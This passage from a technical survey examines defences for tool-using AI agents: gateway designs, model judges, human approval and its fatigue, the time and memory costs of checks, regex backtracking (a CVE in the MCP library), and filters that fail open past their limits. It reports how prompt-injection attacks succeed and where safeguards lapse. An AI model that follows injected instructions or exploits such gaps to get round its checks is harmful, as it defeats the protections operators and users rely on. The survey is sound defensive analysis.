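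Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GATEWAYBENCH*, did run their tests, on seven gateways. They compared how the gateways present tools to the model rather than how they filter arguments. Four "flattened" gateways list every tool at the start. Three "hierarchical" ones let the model search for tools as it needs them. The benchmark has 524 tasks, of which the main experiments used 450. The table gives the averages for each type:

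| Model and gateway type | Harmless tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, flattened | 75.3% | 76.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1, hierarchical | 47.5% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4, flattened | 87.2% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4, hierarchical | 85.1% | 44.7% | 30.9% |

With GPT-5.1, part of the apparent security came from agents failing at tasks in general. One gateway had the lowest attack rates, but its agent completed only 23.3% of harmless tasks, so it also failed at the attacker's tasks. The GPT-5.4 results are more useful because agents completed about the same share of harmless tasks with both types of gateway. Hierarchical gateways reduced indirect attacks, mainly because the model read fewer malicious tool descriptions. They made no difference to direct attacks, where the malicious instruction comes from the user's prompt.

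These results, from a single run, suggest that limiting which tools the model reads about is a useful layer. Argument filters don't examine which tools the model reads about, so the two might combine well, but the benchmark didn't test that. Nearly a third of indirect attacks still succeeded, so a gateway of this kind can't replace checks on the calls themselves.

### Do weak filters lead people to drop human approval?

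A weak filter could make an agent less safe if its owner trusts it too much. Someone who reads that a filter blocked 48 of 48 attacks may turn off approval prompts, which work differently from every other layer. Supabase wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and the company still recommends manual approval and keeping agents away from production data.

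The objection assumes that people read the prompts carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

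The website Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the company's classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a filter misses 10% of harmful calls and a person catches 13.6% of those, 8.6% still get through. Without the person, 10% would get through, so reviewers who approve almost everything add much less protection than they seem to.

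But this doesn't justify replacing the person with just any filter. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its classifier is very different from a list of 22 patterns. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier's miss rate was significantly higher than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it didn't monitor some file edits.

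An agent makes better use of human attention if it asks for approval less often, and only for calls that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or emailing every customer. The form of the question may matter too. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may often reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous, but they seem to read it.

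Before turning off approval, an operator should work out what the agent could do if every text filter failed. If the agent works on a copy of the data, in a sandbox with no network access and no valuable credentials, a bad call may waste little more than an hour's work. None of the filter scores above is good enough to let an agent pay suppliers from the shop's bank account unsupervised.

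## Time added by the checks compared with a model call

Developers of filters often say that checking a tool call takes almost no time. The claim has three premises:

1. A model call takes seconds.
2. A check takes milliseconds.
3. Each tool call goes through the checks once.

Yuan and colleagues argue this way about their filter AEGIS, comparing its few milliseconds with model calls of 1 to 30 seconds.

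Some checks run only on certain calls. If check *i* takes *t*ᵢ on average and runs on a share *f*ᵢ of calls, the expected time added to each call is:

*T* = *f*₁*t*₁ + *f*₂*t*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*t*ₙ

This assumes that the checks run one after another. Checks that run side by side take only as long as the slowest of them.

Suppose the shop's agent has five fixed checks that take 2 ms each, and a model judge that takes 1.2 seconds but runs on only 3% of calls. The fixed checks add 10 ms and the judge adds an average of 36 ms, so *T* is 46 ms. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) measured an agent running on GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step, where a step is one model call and the tool call it produces. The checks would lengthen that step by about 1.2%, or by about 32% if the judge ran on every call.

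### Fixed checks

Two of the published timings come from systems that do more than filter. *DRL* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a layer between a chat program and a database. Before the model writes a query, the layer selects up to five relevant tables. Afterwards, it gets the database's plan for running the query and checks it for slow scans of busy tables. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) reports timings for a system that enforces approval rules on coding agents and records each decision.

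| Check | Measured by | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall's policy rules | Aravind | 0.198 ms on average | the decision alone, in 14 tests |
| SQL rewriting | Pedro and colleagues | 1.87 ms | rewriting one query |
| DRL with PostgreSQL | Mishra and colleagues | 3.9–4.6 ms at the 95th percentile | table selection and query plan, with the database on the same machine |
| DRL with MySQL | Mishra and colleagues | 7.1–8.2 ms at the 95th percentile | the same |
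| AEGIS | Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms at the median | the whole check, with a network round trip inside one machine |
| Approval rules for coding agents | Prifti and colleagues | 33.3 ms | rules, approval tokens and records for one task, without any model calls |

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of calls finish. The rows measure different things, so the table doesn't show which filter is fastest.

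Some of the figures are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. AgentWall's reported 95th percentile of 0.745 ms comes from only 14 tests and is the slowest result, from the first test, a harmless file read. The other 13 averaged 0.156 ms, so the program may have been warming up. For AEGIS, the paper's text gives 14.7 ms at the 95th percentile and 23.1 ms at the 99th, but a chart of the same 1,000 calls shows 16.1 and 20.8 ms. This discrepancy doesn't change the comparison with a model call.

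DRL's timings give little indication of how much time its checks add. On PostgreSQL, the version with all the safeguards took 4.0 ms, less than the 4.6 ms of a version that only selected tables. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to measurement noise. Even the version with no table selection and no safeguards took 4.4 ms, presumably because the test included getting a query plan from the database every time. Selecting the tables took 0.58 ms at the 95th percentile and cut the database description in the model's input by 92%, which should make the model call slightly faster.

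In the system of Prifti and colleagues, evaluating a policy or verifying an approval token took less than 0.05 ms, while adding an entry to the audit log took 0.127 ms and saving a checkpoint took 0.672 ms. The researchers say these disk writes account for most of the added time. But one write of each kind takes only 0.8 ms in total, so a task with 33.3 ms of added time must involve dozens of writes or other work that the small tests didn't cover.

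Prifti and colleagues put the added time at 1.1% of an assumed 3-second model call. This figure covers only the bookkeeping, because the researchers used stand-ins for the models that normally validate the work. A single real validator could take longer than all the bookkeeping.

The evidence supports the second premise well for fixed checks on one machine. Even 33.3 ms is less than 1% of the 3.75-second step, and most of the other checks are several times faster. MAP's check in the kernel adds 28 microseconds.

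### Model judges

A judge is a model, so the second premise doesn't hold for it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge in *StepGuard* and timed it alongside two rivals, ShieldAgent and TS-Guard. Chen and colleagues timed their own judge Safety Sentry and Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to moderate chat.

| Judge | Parameters | Time per call | Tokens written per call |
|---|---|---|---|
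| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.15 s | 3 |
| StepGuard | 4 billion | 0.60 s | 196 |
| ShieldAgent | 7 billion | 0.90 s | 250 |
| TS-Guard | 7 billion | 0.92 s | 222 |
| Safety Sentry | 4 billion | 1.57 s | 78 |

Safety Sentry and StepGuard have the same number of parameters, but Safety Sentry took about 20 ms to generate each token and StepGuard took about 3 ms. Hardware and serving software probably explain most of the difference. Safety Sentry ran on a single NVIDIA A40, a graphics processor from 2020. A judge's published time is therefore a poor guide to its speed on other machines.

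The percentages in the two papers are also hard to compare, because the agents ran at different speeds. Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds is 42% of the GPT-5.5 agent's step. StepGuard's checks took 7.24% of the total task time on AgentDojo. It made 4.22 checks per task, which took 2.53 seconds in total, so a whole task took about 35 seconds. Excluding the checks, that is about 7.7 seconds per tool call. With an agent that took 3.75 seconds per step, as the GPT-5.5 agent did, StepGuard would add 16%.

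The checks that add this time also prevent many attacks. On AgentDojo, StepGuard reduced the attack success rate from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent still completed about 90% of harmless tasks. On the harder AgentDyn tasks, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

Llama Guard 3 is fast because it answers only "safe" or "unsafe", but it is a poor judge of tool calls. Zheng and colleagues used F1, which rewards catching unsafe calls and penalises flagging safe ones, to score judges on calls taken from AgentDojo. Llama Guard 3 scored 26.1% and StepGuard 93.0%. Using a larger model didn't help much either in tests by Chen and colleagues, where each judge had to choose between running a call, asking the user and refusing. Safety Sentry chose correctly 91.0% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the large general models, did so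 72.7% of the time. Safety Sentry had an advantage because it had trained on examples labelled in the same way as the test. On an email service it had never seen, its lead was smaller, at 85.4% against 80.8%.

The order in which a judge writes its answer also affects the delay. Safety Sentry writes short reasoning, then its decision, then an explanation. The agent framework could start an approved call as soon as the decision appears, without waiting for the explanation. StepGuard writes four to seven sentences of analysis before its decision, so the framework must wait for nearly the whole answer.

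All these timings come from short tasks. Chen and colleagues timed 277 steps in 50 tasks, an average of fewer than six steps per task. Both Safety Sentry and StepGuard read the earlier steps before judging a new one, so their input grows as the task goes on. A coding agent that makes hundreds of calls would give them far more to read, which would probably slow them down. Limiting their input to the most recent steps avoids this, but they can then miss harm that builds up slowly.

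### Models that rewrite text

The two "firewalls" that Bhagwatkar and colleagues call lightweight are easy to install because they don't require retraining the agent, but they add one model call before each tool call and another after it. If each model call took 1.2 seconds, they would add 2.4 seconds, or 64% of a 3.75-second step.

The second of them, the Sanitizer, could easily take longer. It returns the cleaned text instead of a judge's verdict, so its time grows with the length of the tool's result. Writing out a web page of 2,000 tokens would take about 6 seconds at StepGuard's speed and 40 seconds at Safety Sentry's. PromptArmor, the rival defence, uses a model to find the suspicious passage and ordinary code to delete it, so the model writes much less unless most of the page is suspicious.

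### Calling a judge only for doubtful cases

*Agent-Sentry* gets most of the benefit of a judge in a small fraction of the time. Before each action runs, a trained classifier uses the sequence of earlier actions and the source of each argument to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. The system allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. For probabilities in between, it looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list built from earlier harmless runs. If the list doesn't settle whether to allow the action, a judge compares the action with the user's request.

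In tests on 5,380 recorded runs, the classifier decided 96.1% of actions, the list 0.8% and the judge 3.1%. The judge takes 1.2 seconds per action and an average run has two actions to check, so using the judge for every action would take 2.4 seconds per run.

| Configuration | Time added per run | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on every action | 2.40 s | 98.0% | 95.4% |
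| Classifier and list, then judge | 0.073 s | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Classifier and list only | under 0.01 s | 93.7% | 96.3% |

The last row leaves out the runs that the classifier and the list couldn't decide. Calling the judge selectively cut the added time by 97% and barely changed the results. The judge had a carefully tuned prompt. With a plain prompt and no other layers, the same model allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks, so calling the judge selectively also makes the system depend less on a well-tuned prompt.

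The 3.1% is an average over very different agents. The judge checked 1.0% of the banking agent's actions and 15.0% of the shopping agent's. The shopping agent's share was higher because shopping agents constantly use values from product pages that outsiders wrote. The judge would add about 0.36 seconds per run for the shopping agent. A simpler version of the system, with hand-written rules in place of the trained classifier, sent 31.0% of actions to the judge, which adds about 0.74 seconds by the formula.

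The share of actions sent to the judge can also change over time. A classifier learns from past runs, so when users start asking for new things, more actions are likely to look doubtful and go to the judge. An operator should record how often the judge runs as well as how long it takes.

The figure of 0.073 seconds leaves out one possible delay. The system needs the source of each argument, so it has the agent's model write extra fields in every tool call. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the fields take 20 tokens per call, two calls take 0.8 seconds longer, about 11 times the delay the judge adds. Software that tracks the sources itself would avoid this.

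Redesigning the agent can slow it down far more than adding a judge. In the same paper, a complete run took 4.30 seconds with Agent-Sentry, 4.26 seconds with the policy system Progent and 26.60 seconds with CaMeL, which divides the work between two models to keep untrusted data away from the planning. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, but the agent completed only 31.0% of harmless tasks.

### Short model calls

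Whether a model call takes seconds depends on the model. StepGuard, a small model, writes nearly 200 tokens in 0.6 seconds. A tool call is often shorter than that, so an agent running on a similar model could finish a step in 0.6 seconds or less.

The example's 46 ms would then be 7.7% of a step instead of 1.2%. AEGIS's median of 8.3 ms would be 1.4%, which is still hard to notice. But a judge of the same size that wrote as much text as the agent would double the time each step takes, so an operator who chose a small model for its speed would lose most of the benefit.

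Prifti and colleagues suggest that teams divide the added time by how long their own model calls take. This is better than quoting someone else's percentage, because the same check can add a negligible or a large share of time depending on the model.

### Scripts that make many calls

Some agents can write a short program that calls a tool many times without returning to the model. If the shop's staff ask which of 200 orders are late, the model might take 3.75 seconds to write a script that then makes 200 tool calls, one to look up each order.

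| Checks on each of the 200 calls | Total time added |
|---|---|
| AgentWall's rules, at 0.198 ms | 0.04 s |
| AEGIS, at 8.3 ms | 1.7 s |
| Five fixed checks and a judge on 3% of calls, at 46 ms | 9.2 s |
| Five fixed checks and a judge on every call, at 1.21 s | 242 s |

The time spent on checks is no longer negligible compared with the time spent in the model. AEGIS takes only a few milliseconds per check but adds 44% to the model time, and running a judge on every call lengthens a few seconds of work to four minutes.

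The script may reach a rate limit before it finishes anyway. AEGIS accepts up to 100 requests a minute from each agent. In Aravind's test of AgentWall, with a limit of 30 shell commands a minute, the filter allowed the first 30 commands and refused the next five. These limits help against an agent stuck in a loop, but a legitimate script can exceed them in a second. The 200 lookups would stop halfway through unless the script was written to wait and try again.

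The shop can avoid most of this delay by giving the agent a tool that takes a list of order numbers and runs one parameterised query. If the agent does need a script, a judge can read the script once before it runs. Fast fixed checks must still examine each call, because the judge may not be able to predict every argument from the script.

### Gateways and DNS lookups

AEGIS's 8.3 ms includes a trip through the network software of a single machine, but a company's gateway may be in another country. A message takes roughly 80 ms to cross the Atlantic and come back, so the same check would take about 90 ms, or 2.4% of a 3.75-second step. If the agent opened a new encrypted connection for every check, it would need about three round trips, and the check would take roughly 250 ms in total. Keeping the connection open avoids the two extra round trips.

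Network distance also slows database checks. DRL requests a query plan from the database before running the query. In the tests, the database was on the same machine, but with a database 80 ms away, that request alone would take longer than all of DRL's other work. Path checks are normally fast, but they can slow down in the same way if the files are on a network drive.

DNS lookups usually add little time to URL checks, because the web client has to look up the host name anyway. A tool that connects to the IP address it has checked only does the lookup earlier. A redirect to another host requires another lookup, but the client would have needed that one too.

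The delay becomes serious when the name server doesn't answer. By default, the usual Linux lookup software waits five seconds before trying again. The tool should set a shorter limit and refuse the call when the limit passes, because it can't check an address that it couldn't look up.

### Occasional slow checks

Averages are the right figures for estimating how much longer a whole task will take, but they don't show how long the user may wait during a single pause.

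If 1% of checks are slow, independently of one another, the chance of at least one slow check in 50 calls is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With AEGIS, even if all 50 checks took the 99th-percentile time of 23.1 ms, they would add only about 1.2 seconds to a task with more than three minutes of model time.

If a judge runs on a busy shared server, some of its calls may wait in a queue. If 1% of them wait 30 seconds, the average rises by only 0.3 seconds per call, but four tasks in ten include a 30-second pause. Fixed checks can have slow cases too, since some text patterns take far longer to match against certain long inputs.

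The operator can set a time limit for each check, but then has to decide what happens to the call when the limit expires. If the filter lets the call run, anyone who can slow the check down can bypass it. Refusing the call is safer, but the agent then has to do something else, which also takes time.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

The formula for *T* includes the time a check takes to run, but not the delay from refusing a harmless call, which the agent usually needs another model call to rewrite. If a share *r* of tool calls each lead to one extra model call of length *M*, the average delay is *rM* per tool call, which has to be added to *T*.

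AEGIS wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. If each of these required one extra step of 3.75 seconds, the average delay would be 45 ms per call, more than five times the median time of the check. Fixing the filter's rule about OR conditions would therefore help more than speeding up the filter.

DRL can have the same problem on a larger scale. When Mishra and colleagues ran its plan check on queries written by three models, about 70% passed even after automatic corrections. The system is designed to rewrite the remaining queries or return them to the model, up to twice. If a model call takes 3.75 seconds and only one query in ten goes back once, the returns add an average of 375 ms per query, while the check itself takes less than 5 ms. Some of those refusals are worth the time, because a slow scan of a busy table can delay other users of the database.

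The StepGuard tests suggest that judges, too, can cost more through their mistakes than through their own running time. With ShieldAgent, the judge made 5.86 checks and took 5.25 seconds per task, which was 12.04% of the total. The two judges' shares imply these times for a whole task:

| | StepGuard | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Everything else | 32.4 s | 38.4 s |
| Whole task | 34.9 s | 43.6 s |

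With the same agent, tasks and tools, ShieldAgent itself took only 2.7 seconds longer than StepGuard, but the rest of the task took 6 seconds longer. The most likely reason is that ShieldAgent blocked more harmless calls, so the agent had to keep trying. In a separate accuracy test, it recognised only 42.3% of safe examples as safe. Operators can compare judges better by timing complete tasks, because most of this difference arose outside the checks.

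### Waiting for a person

Human approval is the slowest step a filter can require. AEGIS pauses the agent until a person decides. It checks for the decision every two seconds, so even an instant approval takes about one second on average to reach the agent.

The formula can treat human approval as a very slow check. If 5% of calls need approval and the user answers in 20 seconds, approval adds an average of one second per call, about 100 times the delay from the five fixed checks. If the user is away, calls that need approval wait for the full five minutes that AEGIS allows. If AEGIS held the 1.2% of calls it wrongly flags for that long, the average delay would be 3.6 seconds per call, nearly as long as another step of the GPT-5.5 agent.

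Judges that can ask questions also ask unnecessary ones. In its main test, Safety Sentry asked a question on 5.05% of the steps it should simply have allowed. On the unfamiliar email service, it did so on 16.49% of such steps. If each answer took 20 seconds, unnecessary questions would add an average of 1.0 second to each harmless step in the main test and 3.3 seconds on the email service, which is about twice as long as the judge itself takes.

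Chen and colleagues let the operator adjust how readily Safety Sentry asks, without retraining it. One setting limits unnecessary questions to 5% of harmless steps, and another limits missed questions to 5% of the steps where it should have asked. The setting that gave the fewest mistakes overall varied by service, and was much more cautious for a password manager than for a ticketing system. The setting doesn't affect outright refusals, so asking less often won't make the judge approve a call it would have refused.

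Some approvals can happen without stopping the agent. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes checking strict limits before or during an action, and softer limits during or after it. When a person has to decide, the deadline depends on how long the action stays reversible. For example, the shop's agent could schedule a customer newsletter to go out in an hour and carry on with other work, and a member of staff could cancel it before then.

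Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task. Checking a soft limit after each action, and slowing the agent when necessary, reduced overruns by 89.5% compared with applying only fixed policies. The simulation doesn't show how much a later check would save a real company. The approach also requires actions that can be undone. The shop can cancel a scheduled newsletter, but if its bank can't recall a payment, the agent has to wait for an answer before sending it.

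## Memory use, worst-case inputs and limits on checking

Filters need memory as well as time. Some of that memory is fixed, because a filter loads its patterns, parser and any model weights before it checks the first call. The rest grows as the agent works. For instance, a parser builds a syntax tree for each query, and a system that tracks where data came from has to keep a record of earlier calls.

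### Fixed memory

A model judge needs far more fixed memory than a set of rules. If it has *N* parameters and stores each in *b* bytes, its weights take *N* × *b* bytes. For 8 billion parameters at two bytes each:

8,000,000,000 × 2 = 16,000,000,000 bytes, or 16 GB

Some filters use much smaller models. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes SONAR, which removes suspected instructions from outside text before the agent's model reads it. SONAR uses DeBERTa-v3-base only to score whether one sentence supports or contradicts another.

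| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR's sentence model | about 0.18 billion | 0.4 GB |
| StepGuard or Safety Sentry | 4 billion | 8 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 16 GB |

A list of 22 patterns takes a few kilobytes of memory, but the program that runs it probably needs tens of megabytes. A more exact comparison is difficult because developers tend to publish timings but not memory use. In their evaluation of AEGIS, Yuan and colleagues report latency to a tenth of a millisecond but give no memory figure.

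Sandboxes use memory too. A container shares the machine's kernel, so most of its memory goes to the programs inside it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and usually a fixed amount of memory. If the shop gave each agent a virtual machine with half a gigabyte, 32 of them would take 16 gigabytes, as much as the large judge's weights. Each additional agent would need another virtual machine but could share the same judge.

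### Memory that grows with the session

A judge also stores intermediate results for every token it reads. Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, and each layer stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A session history of 100,000 tokens would take about 13 GB, nearly as much as the weights, and each session judged at the same time needs its own memory.

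A syntax tree takes very little memory by comparison. If each node takes 100 bytes, the tree for a query with 2,500 words and symbols takes about a quarter of a megabyte, and the filter can discard the tree once it has allowed or blocked the query.

Programs can also leak memory. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, a release of 8 April fixed a leak in MCP server connections that built up about 50 MB an hour when servers reconnected, which would come to 1.2 GB over a full day. The next day's release fixed another leak, in which entries for handling remote permission requests stayed in memory for the whole session.

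### ARM, a record of the whole session

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes ARM, a prototype from April 2026 that sits between an agent and its tool servers. ARM records the session as a graph whose nodes are tool calls, results and the fields within results. Links show which call produced a result and which later calls used it.

ARM gives each source one of five trust levels, with tool descriptions at the bottom and the operator's instructions at the top. If *A*(*c*) is the set of data nodes that a call *c* depends on, directly or through earlier calls, and *τ*(*u*) is the trust level of node *u*, the trust in the call is:

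*T*(*c*) = the minimum of *τ*(*u*) over all *u* in *A*(*c*)

ARM blocks the call if *T*(*c*) is below a threshold. A single untrusted source anywhere in the history can therefore block a call, so ARM has to keep a record of early steps.

Memory grows linearly with the length of the session. Chinaei puts a typical session at around 100 nodes but gives no figure in bytes. ARM refuses any argument longer than 10,000 characters, so 100 nodes with one argument of that length each would take about 1 MB. This limit doesn't apply to results, which could take far more. A record that kept 100 web pages of 1 MB each in full would take 100 MB.

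Total search time can grow faster than memory use, because each check may have to search the whole graph. If every call adds *k* nodes and links, checking *n* calls takes up to about *kn*²/2 steps, so a session ten times as long needs ten times the memory but a hundred times as much searching. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond in three short scenarios, but Chinaei warns against assuming the same for very long histories.

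Deleting old nodes to save memory would be dangerous under ARM's rule, because a call with no data nodes behind it gets the highest trust level. If an operator deleted the node for an untrusted web page, later calls based on that page could count as fully trusted. Replacing the deleted nodes with a single node marked as untrusted would be safer.

ARM also records refused calls, because a refusal can itself reveal information. If the shop's agent is refused access to a salary file, the refusal may reveal that the file exists, and the agent could mention this in an email. ARM can't detect what information the model got from a refusal, so it links the refused call to the next one and refuses that too. Chinaei acknowledges that this will block some harmless calls. Taken literally, the published procedure would also link the second refusal to a third call and refuse that, so one refusal could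 stop all further work. At the least, the procedure would prevent the agent from correcting a faulty argument and trying again.

### Why average times mislead under attack

An average time is a poor guide to a filter under attack, because the attacker can choose the slowest input. If *t*(*x*) is the time a filter takes on input *x*, the figure to know is the worst case for each length *n*:

*W*(*n*) = the maximum of *t*(*x*) over all inputs *x* of length at most *n*

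SONAR took 42 ms on clean text and 325 ms on the hardest attack texts, nearly eight times as long. The attack texts were about three and a half times the length of the clean ones. Datta and colleagues attribute the rest of the increase to closer relationships between the sentences in the attack texts, which require more comparisons.

How the filters compare in speed also depends on the input. PromptArmor took 136 ms on clean text, three times as long as SONAR, but the two took almost the same time on the hardest attacks. Those attacks were meant to control the agent, so text written to slow down the filter could well take longer.

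### Patterns that take exponential time

Filters often describe forbidden text with regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns. Suppose a pattern describes a list as items separated by commas, but its author forgot to exclude commas from the items. The pattern can then divide `Cork,Galway,Sligo` in four ways: as three items, as `Cork,Galway` and `Sligo`, as `Cork` and `Galway,Sligo`, or as one long item. Each comma can be a separator or part of an item, so a list with *k* commas can be divided in 2ᵏ ways.

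A backtracking engine tries one reading at a time. When the text matches the pattern, the engine usually succeeds on an early attempt, so the fault doesn't show up in ordinary tests. But if something after the list prevents a match, the engine may go back and try every other reading before it gives up. At 100 million readings a second, this takes:

| Commas | Readings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 ms |
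| 20 | about 1 million | 10 ms |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 11 seconds |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 3 hours |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 130 days |

The official MCP library for TypeScript had a fault of this kind. An MCP server can publish templates for the addresses of its resources, including addresses that contain a list of values. The library turned each template into a regular expression to match incoming requests. The expression for lists allowed an item to contain commas.

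According to GitLab's advisory of 5 January, *CVE-2026-0621* (2026), the flaw affected servers that used list templates and accepted requests from untrusted clients. One crafted address could keep the processor fully occupied and make the server hang for every client. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) lists versions up to 1.25.1 as affected, with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. Docker's *CVE-2026-0621* lists version 1.25.2 as the fix. The flaw is the only one of its type among the 24 that He and colleagues collected.

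A filter that checks only tool calls wouldn't have caught the crafted address, because the address arrives in a request to read a resource. The filter's own patterns could also have the same weakness.

Node.js normally runs a server's code on a single thread, so one stuck match affects every client. A timer on that thread can't fire until the match finishes, so to enforce a time limit, the server has to run the match in a separate process or worker that it can stop.

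### Engines that read the text once

An automaton-based engine avoids the exponential search. It reads the text one character at a time and tracks every position it could have reached in the pattern. In the list example, it could be inside an item or just after a separator. Two readings that reach the same position can continue in the same ways, so the engine merges them.

If the pattern has *m* positions and the text has *n* characters, the work is at most roughly proportional to *m* × *n*. A list of 300 characters with 40 commas then takes perhaps a few thousand steps instead of a trillion.

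Go's standard library and Google's RE2 work this way, but they lack some features of backtracking engines. For example, a pattern can't require a later word to repeat an earlier one. Faster matching can also take more memory. An engine could build a table of every possible set of positions in advance, but *m* positions can form up to 2ᵐ sets. RE2 therefore computes each set only when a search reaches it, and limits how much memory the sets use.

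A developer who can't change engines can still repair the pattern. If items may not contain commas, each list has only one reading.

### Limits on length, depth and number

A length limit helps if checking time grows moderately with input length. Suppose a pattern takes *n*² steps on *n* characters, and the engine runs 100 million steps a second. Finishing within 10 ms allows 1 million steps, so the limit should be 1,000 characters. At ARM's limit of 10,000 characters, the same pattern would take a second. A length limit doesn't help with the faulty list pattern, which reaches 10 ms after about 20 commas.

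Nesting depth needs a separate limit because many parsers call the same function again for each level and use memory each time, so a short argument with thousands of levels can crash them. AEGIS limits both the depth and the number of pieces of text, but Yuan and colleagues describe no limit on the length of each piece, so a slow pattern matched against a long piece could still delay the gateway.

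ARM's limits are stricter. It allows 100 calls of each tool per session, 100 characters in arguments with names such as `note` or `comment`, and 50 characters in optional text arguments. A harmless delivery instruction such as "Leave with the neighbour at number 12 if nobody answers" is too long for an optional argument. The script that looks up 200 orders would stop halfway. Chinaei did not measure how often these false refusals happen.

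The limit on calls doesn't fully limit ARM's memory either. ARM adds a node for each call before checking it and another if it refuses the call. An agent stuck in a loop would keep enlarging the record after reaching the limit unless the operator ended the session.

### What happens past the limit

If a filter stops checking after 10,000 pieces of text and approves the call, any remaining text reaches the tool unchecked. A filter with such a limit protects the tool only if it fails closed, which means refusing any call it can't finish checking.

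AEGIS fails closed, meaning that it blocks a call it cannot fully check. Yuan and colleagues tested it with harmful text nested 9, 20 and 50 levels deep. It found the text at 9 and 20 levels, and it blocked the call with 50 levels because that exceeded its limit of 32. ARM refuses an argument that is too long without checking its content.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had stopped enforcing deny rules on very long chains of commands and asked the user instead. Cyber Security News attributes this to a performance measure that capped the number of checks, and says version 2.1.90 fixed it. But for that version, Anthropic mentions weakened deny rules only in connection with PowerShell, a different shell from Bash. Version 2.1.98, of 9 April, restored some Bash deny rules that had turned into prompts,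 but Anthropic's entry concerns piped commands that change directory, not long chains.

Asking the user is safer than running the command unchecked, but weaker than enforcing the rule the user wrote, because people approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts and a very long command is especially hard to read. A filter that reaches its limit should refuse the whole command and tell the model to split it into shorter ones that the filter can check in full.

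Model judges have a limit too, because a model can read only so much text at once. In Claude Code 2.1.108, Anthropic fixed a case where the session history had become too long for the safety classifier and the agent asked the user for permission.

The software around the filter has to fail closed as well. Designing a filter to block calls it can't check doesn't help if the filter crashes or hangs and the agent framework runs the call after a timeout. Since version 2.1.83, Claude Code has had a setting that makes it exit if its sandbox can't start. Without the setting, it runs commands unsandboxed. Version 2.1.94 added a warning to the VS Code extension for settings files that Claude Code can't read, because the permission rules in those files don't apply.

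Failing closed lets an attacker interrupt the agent's work. A planted web page could lead the model to write oversized arguments, and the filter would refuse each one. For the shop, a late sales report is usually a smaller loss than an unchecked command. An agent that controls a refrigerated warehouse needs a different arrangement, because refusing every call could spoil the stock. Its operator could let a simple thermostat take over whenever the filter can't finish a check.
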